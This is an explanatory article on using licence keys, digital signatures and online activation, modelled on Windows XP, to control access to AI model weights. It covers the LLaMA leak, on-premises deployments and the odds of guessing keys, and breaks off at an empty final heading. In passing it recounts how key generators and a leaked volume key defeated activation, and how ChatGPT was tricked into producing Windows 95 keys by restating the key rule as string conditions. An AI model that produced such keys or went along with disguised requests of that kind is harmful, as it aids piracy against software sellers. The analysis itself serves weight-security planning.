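# Licence keys and online activation as a way to control access to frontier AI model weights

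## Product keys, online activation and model weights

A product key, or licence key, is a code that a software seller gives to a licensed user, who must enter it before the software will work. Many sellers also use online activation, in which the seller's server confirms the key and usually ties it to one machine. Microsoft tried activation in a few national editions of Office in the late 1990s, then introduced it worldwide in 2001 with Windows XP and Office XP. Windows has used some form of activation ever since.

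Developers of large AI models have a similar problem. The valuable part of a model is its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A customer with that file on its own computers can run the model, or pass it on, without the developer finding out. Developers could try to copy the software industry by supplying the weights with a key and making the model run only after a server approves the key. Whether this would work depends on where a product key is checked and on how a file of weights differs from a program like Windows.

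### What a seller can ask of a code

When a customer types in a code, the seller may want to know three separate things:

1. Is the code well formed?
2. Did the seller issue it, and to whom?
3. Is the customer using it within the licence, for example on one computer and not on fifty?

A program can check whether a product key has a valid form without a network connection, because it needs only the key and the program's own rules. It checks that the key has the right length, uses only permitted characters and passes an arithmetic test.

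The characters in a code don't show that anybody paid for it, so checking whether the seller issued it requires the seller's records. A seller could ship the whole list of issued codes with the program, but for a mass-market product that list is very long. Microsoft's list of valid Windows XP keys had about a billion entries in 2002, and Microsoft kept it on its own servers. A seller can more easily ship a short list of known bad codes.

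A program on its own has even more trouble checking whether the customer is keeping to the licence, because that depends on what happens on other machines. A copy of Windows in one office cannot detect a second copy installed across town with the same key, so someone in contact with both has to count them. Once the seller's server has tied a key to a particular computer, though, the program can keep checking offline that it is still on that computer.

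For organisations' software, Microsoft's *Activation Error Codes for Volume Activation* lists separate error messages for a key that the server finds invalid, a key that Microsoft has blocked, and a key that has used up its permitted activations. The distinction between invalid and overused keys is less clear for home users. According to Microsoft's *Get help with Windows activation errors*, which covers Windows 10 and 11, each key belongs to one user and one device, and Microsoft marks a key as not valid if people try it on several devices.

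### Signing a code

An arithmetic test alone is weak protection, since anyone who knows the rule for checking a code can use it to write one. Digital signatures use different keys for writing and checking. The seller generates two matching numbers, a secret key and a public key. It uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message, such as a serial number, and prints the message and signature together as the product key. The program contains only the public key, which is enough to verify a signature but, if the scheme is sound, is of no practical help in making one.

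*Short signatures from the Weil pairing*, by Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, gave product registration as a leading use for the signature scheme it proposed in 2001. The secret key is a random number x, and the public key is v = gˣ, where g is a publicly known element of a mathematical group. To sign a message, the seller converts it into another element h of the group and computes hˣ. The verifier then tests whether raising h to the same exponent that turns g into v gives the signature. In the groups they chose, this test is easy, but computing hˣ without knowing x was, as far as anyone knew, infeasible. They aimed for a scheme in which an attacker who can obtain valid signatures on any messages he likes still can't produce one for a new message. That suits product keys, since a pirate can always buy a few genuine ones to study.

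Digital signatures are hard to fit in a product key because a person has to type the key in. RSA and DSA, the two most common schemes of the time, produced signatures of 1,024 and 320 bits. Windows XP keys use an alphabet of 24 characters, so each character carries about 4.6 bits, and a 320-bit signature would take 70 characters. Boneh and colleagues achieved comparable security with 154 bits, or 34 characters. Even their shortest signature, at 126 bits, needs 28 characters, while Microsoft's keys had only 25 for the signature and serial number together. Other things being equal, a shorter signature is easier to forge, so a seller who wants a code that customers can type gives up some security.

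Even an unforgeable signature shows only that someone with the seller's secret key made the code. A stolen code will still pass the signature check, and so will one the seller has since cancelled.

### How Windows XP did it

Windows XP is a good case to study because there are two accounts of its activation system. Microsoft published a technical bulletin, and the Berlin start-up Fully Licensed took apart a pre-release version and described what it found in *Inside Windows Product Activation* (2001). The start-up kept some passages deliberately vague to avoid helping attackers. Microsoft took the publication calmly and regarded reverse engineering of the technology as inevitable, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft Downplays Activation Whitepaper* (2001).

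The product key has 25 characters in five groups of five. About 3 × 10³⁴ combinations are possible, which is roughly 115 bits of information. Fully Licensed found that about 32 of those bits hold a serial number of nine decimal digits. The remainder, a little over 80 bits, is a digital signature. The setup program checks the signature offline against a public key built into Windows, and if that fails it tries the next of several. Fully Licensed guessed that the public keys might correspond to different editions of the product, or to different parties entitled to issue product keys.

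The setup program then derives a second number, the product ID, from the key. It contains the serial number, a note of which public key matched, and a few random digits. It leaves out the signature, an omission that Microsoft corrected a year later.

Windows then collects ten pieces of information about the computer's hardware, including the graphics adapter, the network adapter's address, the processor type, the approximate amount of memory and the serial number of the disk volume. It puts each through a hash, a one-way calculation that turns any input into a fixed-length number, except for memory, where it records only a size range. For most items it keeps only a few bits of the hash, so the full description fits in eight bytes.

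Microsoft deliberately discarded much of the hardware information to protect privacy. In its bulletin's example, the processor's 96-bit serial number is reduced to a six-bit hash. Six bits can take 64 values, and people bought over 100 million PCs in the preceding year, so each value would cover roughly 1.5 million of those machines. Microsoft acknowledged that two different PCs could produce the same hardware hash, so the licence is tied to a rough description of a computer rather than a unique identity.

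The product ID and the hardware hash together make up the installation ID, which goes to Microsoft. To activate over the internet, the user's computer sends three short messages: a handshake, a licence request and an acknowledgement. If the server accepts the request, it returns a certificate of about nine kilobytes, digitally signed by Microsoft so that nobody can alter or forge it. A customer without an internet connection can telephone instead, read out the installation ID as 50 digits, and type in the 42-digit confirmation ID that the agent reads back.

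In online activation, the signature in the product key is evidence that Microsoft made the key, while the signature on the certificate is evidence that Microsoft's server accepted an installation with that key on hardware roughly matching the current machine's.

Microsoft let people use Windows for 30 days, or start Office 50 times, before they had to activate the software.

After activation, Windows keeps a snapshot of the hardware values and compares it with the machine at each login. This is meant to catch people who activate one computer and then clone its disk onto others. The comparison allows some change so that users can make legitimate upgrades. Under the final rules, if a desktop PC's network adapter stayed the same, the user had to reactivate only after six or more of the other nine values changed. If the adapter had changed, or the PC never had one, four changes were enough. Fully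 Licensed, which described the pre-release version, reported a simpler rule of more than three changes out of ten. Portable computers that fit a docking station were allowed three extra changes, because docking makes hardware appear and disappear.

Microsoft's activation rules were generous in practice. In the company's own example, a user could replace the motherboard, processor, graphics adapter and CD drive, double the memory and add a second hard disk without having to reactivate. Swapping the same part several times counted as one change. Users could reactivate any number of times on the same or similar hardware, and the server would automatically approve four activations a year on substantially different hardware.

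Microsoft's server is involved only at activation and when the hardware changes. A licence check running on the customer's computer makes every later comparison and either lets the user in or locks the machine. A determined owner can tamper with this software, and Microsoft did not claim otherwise. Its stated target was casual copying, in which people install one purchased copy on several PCs. Microsoft estimated that this made up as much as half of all software piracy.

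### Volume keys and revocation

Most Windows XP users never saw any of this. Microsoft expected more than 80% of new PCs to arrive already activated. Some manufacturers pre-activated Windows by locking it to information stored in the PC's BIOS, the basic software built into its circuit board. Windows checked the BIOS for that information at start-up, without contacting Microsoft or using a hardware hash.

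Large organisations got a different exemption, the volume key, which is one product key that an organisation may use on many machines. In Windows XP, a volume key required no activation or hardware check and had no limit on the number of installations, because a company setting up thousands of PCs from one disk image does not want each of them to contact Microsoft. But of the three things a seller might want to know about a code, Microsoft could then check only what the setup program could establish offline, so a leaked volume key would work for anybody.

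When a product key leaks, the seller can revoke it, making a once-valid key invalid, but it is hard to get that information to the machines that check keys. For example, a Windows XP disc made in 2001 has no list of the keys Microsoft revoked in 2002.

Microsoft responded in September 2002 with Service Pack 1, a bundle of updates. *Technical Details of SP1 changes to Microsoft Product Activation for Windows XP* (Schulman, 2002) reprints the company's bulletin, which describes two lists. The service pack carried a list of two product IDs, belonging to two volume keys that Microsoft had found in most pirated installations. It checked the user's PC against this list and would not install if it found either ID. The other was the list of about a billion keys that Microsoft had really manufactured. When a user visited the Windows Update website, the site compared a hash of the installed key with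 that list.

Service Pack 1 also made the computer send the product key, which the installation ID had omitted. The key was sent in full over the internet or as a hash by telephone, and activation failed if Microsoft had never made it. Previously, the server received only the product ID derived from the key, so a made-up key could pass if it had the right form. The service pack also gave customers three days to reactivate after a big hardware change, where previously they had to do it immediately.

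These measures were effective because users came back to Microsoft for security fixes, which they could get only by passing the check. A PC that never contacted Microsoft again kept running as before with its revoked key.

Later versions of Windows ended the volume exemption. Microsoft's *Learn About Product Activation* describes two replacements, as they stood in Windows 7. A Multiple Activation Key works for a limited number of activations, which Microsoft's servers count. With the Key Management Service, the organisation runs an activation server on its own network, and individual PCs never contact Microsoft. The server activates ordinary PCs only once at least 25 machines are using it. This arrangement suits customers who dislike having their computers report to a supplier, but it moves part of the seller's record-keeping onto the customer's premises.

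### What a file of weights contains

An AI language model is a very long calculation that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. Developers set them by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predictions. California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. The law counts a general-purpose model as a "frontier" model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. The weights hold the result of all the computing a developer has paid for. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise notes that they capture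 what the model has learned, so people who have them can reuse or adapt the model.

Safetensors is a widely used, simple file format for model weights from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, the first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is ordinary text that names each block of numbers and records its type, shape and position in the file. The numbers follow the header. At two bytes per number, a block of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns takes up about two megabytes, and a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes.

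To run the model, a person needs three things besides the file. The first is the architecture, which specifies the order in which the calculation uses the blocks of weights and what it does between them. The second is a program to carry out the calculation. The program splits the user's text into small pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers, multiplies those lists by one block of weights after another, and produces a score for every possible next piece of text. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without changing the weights. The third is hardware with enough fast memory to hold the weights. A 200-gigabyte file needs several specialised processors rather than a home PC. This keeps casual users out, but an organisation that can afford the machines can run them without anyone's permission.

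Microsoft could include instructions in Windows XP that verify a signature, compare the hardware and stop the program if a check fails. A weights file in the Safetensors format contains no instructions, so it cannot do the same. PyTorch's *Safetensors* presents this as an advantage, because the file holds only a header and raw data, and loading it cannot run code on the user's machine. Hugging Face designed the format to replace pickle, an older format that could run code when loaded, because hidden code in a downloaded model is a security risk. A developer might write a licence number into the header, but it would only be text, and a program reading the file could ignore it.

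A licence check like the one in Windows has to be in the program that loads the weights, and that program is easier to replace than Windows. Several independent frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, can read the same Safetensors file. A person who removes the check from Windows has to keep the rest of it working, but anyone with readable weights and a known architecture can use another program that has no check.

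Weights also don't require the customer to come back to the developer, and that need is what made revocation effective in 2002. The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights developers put online for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that people can use and modify such models without oversight or control by the original developer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer cannot recall published weights or impose a fix on the copies. A licensed copy on a customer's own machine starts out in fewer hands, but the file behaves the same way and will give the same answers in five years, even without further contact with the developer.

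## The proposal to put a licence key on model weights

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, suggested that developers could keep some control over a copy of a model's weights by giving it a licence key that expires. He was writing about how developers should share models that have both useful and harmful applications. He favoured structured access, in which people can use a model but never get enough information to change it or build their own version. One of his examples was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Customers sent it text over a network and received its answers, while the weights stayed with OpenAI.

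Shevlane pointed out that a weights file is both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which does useful work on a suitable computer. A developer that sends customers the file gives them both, while one that runs the model on its own servers can let customers use the tool without giving them the information. He compared the second arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

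Shevlane still considered how a developer could control a model that runs on the user's own hardware. The developer could send the software only to selected users, and could add a licence-key system so that the software works only after the user enters a valid key. In theory, he wrote, this could help to limit who uses the software, and the developer could also revoke access if the licence is time-limited. He gave the idea two sentences and did not include a design for the key or the program that would check it. He expected such methods to be less secure than their cloud equivalents, and the developer could not directly monitor how people used the software. He called structured access for local models "an uphill struggle".

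The time limit is the most promising part of the suggestion. Revoking a Windows XP key did nothing to a PC that never contacted Microsoft again, whereas software with an expiring licence stops working unless the developer renews it. A one-week licence lets the developer cut off a customer within a week, but a customer whose connection fails for longer than that also loses the model. A one-year licence causes fewer interruptions but gives a misbehaving customer up to a year of further use. In either case, software on the customer's computer has to check the date and stop the model if the licence has expired.

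Shevlane's chapter also describes a case relevant to licence checks, although he used it to make a different point. In 2019, researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. This stopped only the users who didn't find substitute code online. A licence check in the program that loads the weights has the same weakness, because users can replace that program.

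### What the key would be for

People who talk about "gating" a model may have any of four aims in mind:

- admitting only approved users
- stopping those users from passing the weights on
- withdrawing access later, for instance because a customer has broken the terms or the model has turned out to be more dangerous than expected
- seeing what people use the model for, or limiting it

Software sellers designed product keys to control who could install their programs. Activation partly prevented buyers from sharing their software by restricting where a copy would run. Microsoft could tolerate duplicate Windows XP discs as long as the copies would not keep working without activation. For a model developer, a readable duplicate of the weights is a serious loss even before anyone runs it.

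Microsoft later added a way to withdraw access, using lists of bad keys. Withdrawal matters more for AI than for office software because developers learn about a model's effects after they release it. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are clear. The ability to withdraw a model partly addresses this problem, and an expiring key would do the same for a local copy, provided nobody bypasses the check.

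A seller can limit a program's functions by issuing different product keys for a basic and a full edition, but the keys don't control what customers use those functions for. Windows activation, for example, doesn't check what a customer writes. With GPT-3, OpenAI considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe, prohibited spam, and judged social media posts case by case. A customer could do all three with the same weights, so a key that only identifies the customer can't allow one use and block another. OpenAI could enforce its rules because every request passed through its servers. A developer that relies on a key has to decide in advance whether to trust the customer with everything the model can do.

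### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta released a language model called LLaMA. According to CyberScoop, Meta made the model and its weights fully available, but only to researchers whom it approved case by case. Approval came before the download, and there was no technical restraint afterwards.

In early March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly as torrents, which let users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Someone submitted a request to add a torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, where it had published the code. Meta had also already made the architecture public, so outsiders had lacked only the weights.

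Meta's procedure served only one of the four aims, admission. Meta could turn down applicants, but refusing them became pointless once a single copy leaked. It also could not withdraw copies or see what people did with them.

A product key that worked like the one in Windows would probably not have saved the arrangement. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, an independent program that could run LLaMA's weights on a laptop. His program would not have included any check that Meta had built into its own.

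Meta's terms did influence some people. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a Stanford team that had trained a variant of LLaMA called Alpaca and held back its weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The article called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers kept to the rules. Microsoft aimed activation at casual copiers, who might well comply if copying became a little inconvenient. That target is reasonable for a company losing sales but poor for a developer worried about misuse, since the people it most wants to exclude are the least likely to respect a licence.

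The leak also caused Meta political trouble. In a June 2023 letter, U.S. senators asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, how the company had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also asked how Meta was changing its policies now that the model was available without restraint.

With Llama 2, published in July 2023, Meta stopped trying to confine the weights to a small group of researchers. The licence allowed most businesses to use the model commercially, and people could get the weights by accepting the terms and filling in a form, which recorded who had asked for them. Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025 kept roughly this arrangement.

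The LLaMA leak is only a partial guide to what would happen with a commercial licence, because Meta gave the model to outside researchers for free. A developer selling a few expensive licences could examine each customer's security and bind the customer by contract, and the customer would have more to lose from a leak. The developer would still depend on the customer's conduct once the customer had the file.

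### Why weights leave the developer's servers

Given these risks, a developer might prefer never to distribute the weights, but some uses make that impractical. Shevlane's example was a driverless car, which cannot count on a strong internet connection and so needs its model on board.

Other customers have a good connection but don't want to send their data over it. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, listed regulation, sovereignty, latency and data volume as the obstacles. Sovereignty here means a requirement to keep data under a particular country's or organisation's control, and latency is the delay between sending a request and getting the answer. Shirodkar, who runs Google's business in this area, wrote that such organisations previously had to make do with open-source models and often assemble the hardware and software themselves.

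Worries about confidentiality have grown since then. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported that companies increasingly want guaranteed control of their data and are looking to open models. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Tom's Hardware) relays a report that large technology companies are limiting their use of advanced models to protect intellectual property. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to be flexible about where their models run, because customers they refuse can switch to an open-weight model.

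Most of these customers don't need a readable copy of the weights, though. A bank that must keep its records in the building needs the model to run there, but it doesn't need to open the file, copy it or load it into a program of its choice. A developer can therefore try to meet the bank's needs while keeping control of the machine, as in the largest recent deal.

### Proprietary models on customers' premises

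When Google announced its plans in 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model that businesses would be able to run on their own premises. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not support this for their latest models. By December 2026, customers could run models from all three companies on their own premises.

Anthropic's arrangement dates from 2 December 2026 and uses AI Factories, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer provides space and power in its own data centre, and AWS installs and operates the computers that run Anthropic's Claude models. The customer's requests and the model's answers stay inside the building. Amazon named the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the interested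 organisations. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as available, with Claude Fable in a limited number of regions.

The hardware is in the customer's building, but the customer does not run it. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were becoming available through the same service and that each site stays connected to an AWS region for management. In practice this is close to hosted access, in which the developer or its cloud partner runs the servers, except that here the servers are in the customer's data centre. AWS can decide who gets the service and stop providing it without relying on a code that the customer types in.

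Amazon says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements. It also says that its Nitro v7 hardware was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run on customers' sites, according to Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*. Amazon's public description of Nitro v7 is mostly about customer privacy, as the hardware is supposed to prevent both AWS and the model's developer from reading the customer's data. Banks want that privacy, but it stops Anthropic from reviewing a customer's requests for signs of misuse, which is one of a developer's usual controls. Automated checks inside the facility could still block some requests.

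Google's version can give the customer more independence. Google Distributed Cloud is a managed system that runs at the customer's site, on hardware bought from Google or another supplier. It comes in a connected form and an air-gapped form, which has no link to outside networks. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that the air-gapped version of Gemini became generally available on 27 August 2025, while the connected version was still in preview. Google said that customers including GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, and KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, had given it early feedback.

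An air-gapped machine can't contact an activation server, so the online half of Microsoft's system would not work there. A person could instead carry a request out and bring a confirmation back, as with telephone activation. If licences expired, somebody would have to repeat the trip at every renewal, and the developer would learn nothing between renewals. Google relies on more than the customer's good behaviour to protect the weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* points to training on protecting weights in use with processor features designed to hide them from the machine's owner.

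The published case closest to Shevlane's local deployment is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced the agreement. The supercomputer, Venado, has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and researchers from Los Alamos and two other national laboratories share it.

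Vox sent a reporter to Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived there in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model. By late August, o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, where the laboratory planned to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

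OpenAI's announcement also promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" at the laboratory, with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances advising on safety. People can judge what a model is being used for, which a product key can't do. But this method depends on the laboratory telling OpenAI what it is doing, and a developer could hardly repeat it for thousands of ordinary customers. The guards and briefcases protected the weights on the journey, but after that OpenAI relied heavily on the security of the laboratory, which already held nuclear secrets.

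## Guessed, unallocated and leaked codes

OpenAI could send armed guards with one copy of o3, but a developer with thousands of customers would need something cheaper, such as a licence key. It would then face the software industry's old problem of people without a licence getting hold of working codes. Some make up a code and others use one that the seller issued to somebody else, and whether the code works depends on its status.

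| Status of the code | Meaning | Offline check on the user's machine | Check against the seller's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | Breaks the format rules | Fails | Fails |
| Unallocated | Fits the rules, but the seller never issued it | Passes | Fails |
| Issued | The seller gave it to a customer | Passes | Passes |
| Leaked | An issued code that has reached other people | Passes | Passes until the seller notices |
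| Revoked | An issued code that the seller has withdrawn | Passes, unless the machine has an up-to-date list of revoked codes | Fails |

A code that a customer posts on a forum still matches its entry in the seller's records, so the seller can discover the leak only by finding the posting or noticing that the code is being used in too many places.

### How long a guess takes

The key space is the set of all codes that a format allows. If it contains N codes and the seller has issued K of them at random, a random guess matches an issued code with probability K/N, so a guesser needs about N/K tries on average. The chance of at least one match in m tries is roughly 1 − e^(−mK/N). Half of all guessers would therefore succeed within about 0.7 × N/K tries, but more than a third would still have no match after N/K tries.

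Suppose a developer has issued 10,000 codes of 40 random bits each. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion codes, so guessing an issued one takes about 110 million tries on average. The time this takes depends on where guessers can test their codes. If the developer ships a list of issued codes with its software, even in hashed form, guessers can test codes on their own computer. At a million tests a second, they would expect a match in under two minutes. If the list is only on the developer's server, which accepts ten attempts a minute, the same search would take about 21 years.

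| Random bits per code | Average tries, with 10,000 codes issued | Offline, at a million tests a second | On a server, at ten attempts a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 110 million | Under 2 minutes | 21 years |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 58 years | 350 million years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁴ | 10²¹ years | 6 × 10²⁷ years |

An attacker with many computers or network addresses could shorten some of these times. A thousand computers would cut the 58 years for a 64-bit code to about three weeks. The 21 years for a 40-bit code applies only if the server's limit covers all attempts together. If the limit applies to each network address separately, somebody with 10,000 addresses would expect a match in about 18 hours. No realistic number of computers or addresses would make guessing a 128-bit code practical.

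Long codes also add little inconvenience. A 128-bit code takes 28 characters in the Windows XP alphabet, three more than a Windows XP key. A model developer doesn't even need a code short enough to type, because an organisation that can install a 200-gigabyte file of weights can also install a small licence file. Unlike a product key, that file has room for a full-length digital signature.

Random guessing was already hopeless against Windows XP. Microsoft had made about a billion keys out of some 3 × 10³⁴ possible 25-character strings, so a random string had about one chance in 3 × 10²⁵ of being a real key. At a million tests a second, finding a match would take around a trillion years. People who wanted free software instead looked for weaknesses in the rule that determined which keys were valid.

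### Windows 95 and key generators

Windows 95 had no online activation, so its setup program could check only the characters of a product key. The main test required seven digits to add up to a multiple of seven. About a seventh of the ten million possible strings, or roughly 1.4 million, would pass. The other conditions were also easy to meet. A longer string would have been just as easy to guess, because about a seventh of all strings would still have passed.

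The rule for valid Windows 95 keys is simple enough that a YouTuber got ChatGPT to produce usable ones by describing the rule as a set of conditions for a string, according to TweakTown's *Someone tricked ChatGPT into becoming a keygen, creating usable Windows 95 keys*. ChatGPT had some trouble when all the conditions were in one convoluted paragraph.

A key generator is a program that produces codes of this kind. Its author studies the licence check inside the software, works out the rule, and writes the program to construct codes that satisfy it. This takes some skill, but only one person has to do it, because everybody else can run the program. A large key space gives no protection, because the generator constructs valid codes directly instead of searching for them.

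The system used to sell the computer game Quake prevented customers from reusing codes, but a code generator still defeated it. A 1996 CD held the game in locked form. The unlocking program displayed a challenge, and a customer who paid by telephone received a matching serial number. Each serial number worked only for its own challenge, so a leaked one was useless. But as Fabien Sanglard explains in his history of the system, the serial number contained no secret and served only as proof of payment. The program on the disc could calculate the correct serial number itself. A group called GNOMON released a tool that did the same calculation for anyone 39 days after the CD reached the shops.

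Digital signatures fix this weakness because the customer's machine holds nothing that can make a valid code. Someone writing a key generator would have to forge signatures or obtain the seller's secret key. A developer starting today has no reason to repeat the mistakes of Windows 95 or Quake.

### Codes the seller never issued

A generated code can pass the offline check on a customer's machine but fail on the seller's server, which can look it up in a list of the codes the seller has made.

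Microsoft's activation server could not make this comparison until 2002, when Service Pack 1 added the product key to activation. The bulletin that Schulman reprints says the change was meant to protect against "product key cracks by determined software pirates".

For telephone activation, where customers read the installation ID aloud, Microsoft added only four digits for a hash of the key. Four digits can take 10,000 values, so the telephone check was presumably much coarser than the online one.

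Microsoft's list recorded the keys it had manufactured, whether or not customers had bought them, so someone who copied the key from an unsold box would have passed. To catch that, a seller has to record each sale as well as each code, which requires shops to report their sales.

A typical modern hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes of Microsoft's billion keys would fill 32 gigabytes, or more than 40 CDs. The hypothetical developer with 10,000 codes could fit its hashes into 320 kilobytes and send the list to every customer. An unallocated code would then fail even on an offline machine. However, anybody with the software could test guesses offline, which would defeat 40-bit codes but not 128-bit ones. The developer would also have to send out a new list whenever it signed up a customer. A signature avoids this, since an old copy of the software can verify a new customer's code.

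Failed attempts can also help the seller detect problems. If the format check is strong, a mistyped key will almost always be malformed. Under the Windows 95 rule, a seventh of random strings would look like real keys, so a well-formed but unknown code would be weak evidence of a problem. With an 80-bit signature, a random string passes about once in 10²⁴ attempts. The seller should therefore investigate any code that has a valid signature but no entry in the records, because either someone has forged a signature or stolen the secret key, or the seller has kept poor records.

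Coding Horror's *Software Registration Keys* describes a vendor whose program notified it, and included the user's network address, when someone entered a false key. For software that needed no internet connection, the vendor counted 45 pirated keys for each legitimate one. The count comes from one unnamed company, so it is weak evidence about piracy in general. It would also miss every machine that never went online.

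The same method works for AI services. In 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy server that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for models, attempts with stolen keys, or probes for exposed configuration files. Symantec could treat every request as suspicious because the decoy had no customers, whereas a real service has to pick the bad attempts out of ordinary traffic. If a model runs on a customer's own disconnected machine, the developer cannot see failed attempts at all.

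### When a made-up code belongs to a customer

A generated code may match one that a customer has paid for. Suppose the rule accepts V codes, the seller has sold K of them, and pirates generate M of them at random. About M × K/V of the pirates' codes will match a customer's. If the rule accepts a billion codes, the seller has sold ten million and pirates generate a million, about 10,000 will match.

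This happened to Malwarebytes, a security software company. VentureBeat's *Malwarebytes offers pirates and duped customers 12 months* quotes its chief executive, Marcin Kleczynski, who said he had picked "a very insecure license key algorithm" when he thought he was building a product for a few people. Anyone could easily generate a key, and with so many in circulation, a pirate's key might match one that somebody else had bought. CIO's *Malwarebytes offers amnesty to pirates amid licensing overhaul* reported that bogus keys did overlap with legitimate ones as the number of users grew. Softpedia's *Every Malwarebytes user will have a legitimate product key* (2015) reported that the scheme had been adequate for a small number of serial numbers but not for the company's later sales.

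Malwarebytes could not determine who was entitled to what by comparing keys with its records. A pirate and a customer with the same key both have an issued code, so a server that checks only the code must accept both or reject both. Its records were also poor. Malwarebytes had sold some keys itself, resellers had sold others, and it had given some away without keeping track. Kleczynski said there were tens of millions of keys, too many to examine by hand.

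In June 2015 Malwarebytes offered an amnesty for pirated keys. Users who said they had bought their key received a new one for the same period. Those who said they had downloaded it, or weren't sure where it came from, got 12 months free of a product that normally cost $24.95 a year. The old keys would later stop working. As bit-tech's *Malwarebytes launches pirated key amnesty* (2015) explains, this let the company block leaked keys without cutting off people who had unknowingly paid for a stolen or generated one. At least one paying customer was annoyed and asked for a refund.

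A model developer can make accidental matches extremely unlikely by using long random codes. With 10,000 customers and random 128-bit codes, the chance that a trillion made-up codes would include a customer's is about one in 3 × 10²². The record-keeping problem is harder to avoid if the developer sells through cloud companies and resellers, because it may not know which organisation holds a code it needs to revoke.

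### The leaked Windows XP volume key

The most famous Windows XP key was a genuine volume key that somebody leaked before the product went on sale, not one that was guessed or generated. Dave Plummer, who worked on the first version of Windows activation, called it "a disastrous leak" in October 2025. According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *Legendary Microsoft developer reveals the true story*, a piracy group named devils0wn circulated the key five weeks before the official release.

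Like other Windows XP volume keys, the leaked key let any PC skip activation. The pirates also needed the special installation disc that Microsoft supplied to volume customers. They obtained it and put its contents online with the key as a single download of about 455 megabytes, which took around a day with a modem or about two hours with an early broadband connection. Windows Latest, in an article for the 25th anniversary of Windows XP, put the number of PCs that skipped activation this way in the hundreds of thousands.

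A better key format would not have prevented this. Microsoft had signed the leaked key, so its signature would have been valid even if it had been 1,000 bits long. The key would also have passed a check against Microsoft's list of manufactured keys until somebody removed it or marked it as bad. According to Windows Latest, the assumption was that volume keys would stay inside the companies that bought them.

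Plummer, recalling events from 24 years earlier, said that activation sent the product key to Microsoft from the start, but Microsoft's 2002 bulletin presents that as a change in Service Pack 1. This doesn't affect his main point, since the leaked key avoided activation altogether.

### Revoking a leaked code

Microsoft responded in Service Pack 1 by blocking two widely pirated volume keys. It used a revocation list, which names codes that a program or server should no longer accept. Such a list can be very short, but it covers only the leaks the seller knew about when making it. A list of valid codes, like the one on Microsoft's servers, also excludes all made-up codes.

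Revoking a volume key would normally hurt the organisation that bought it, because a single key may be in use on thousands of its machines. Microsoft could block these two keys without locking out legitimate users because, according to its bulletin, no customer had ever used either one in a production deployment. The famous leaked key was very probably one of the two, though the bulletin identifies them only by product ID. If so, it was a genuine key that no company was using to run its PCs.

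The bulletin also promised volume customers that their existing keys would keep working, and said that the algorithm behind them was not changing. A seller that has issued keys to thousands of organisations can't easily abandon the key format, even when some keys have leaked.

Many organisations kept their volume key in a setup file so that technicians could install Windows on many PCs without typing it, but anyone who could open the file could read the key. To reduce this exposure in future, Microsoft's Service Pack 1 let organisations encrypt the key in the file and make the encrypted version expire after 5 to 60 days, so it would be useless to anyone who copied the file later. Microsoft conceded that this was "not a panacea", since the underlying key was still valid.

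A developer of local models could likewise give each machine a short-lived permit and keep the long-lived key somewhere safer. A leaked permit would then expire even if nobody noticed the leak. But a missed renewal would stop the model, as with any expiring licence.

### Stolen keys for AI services

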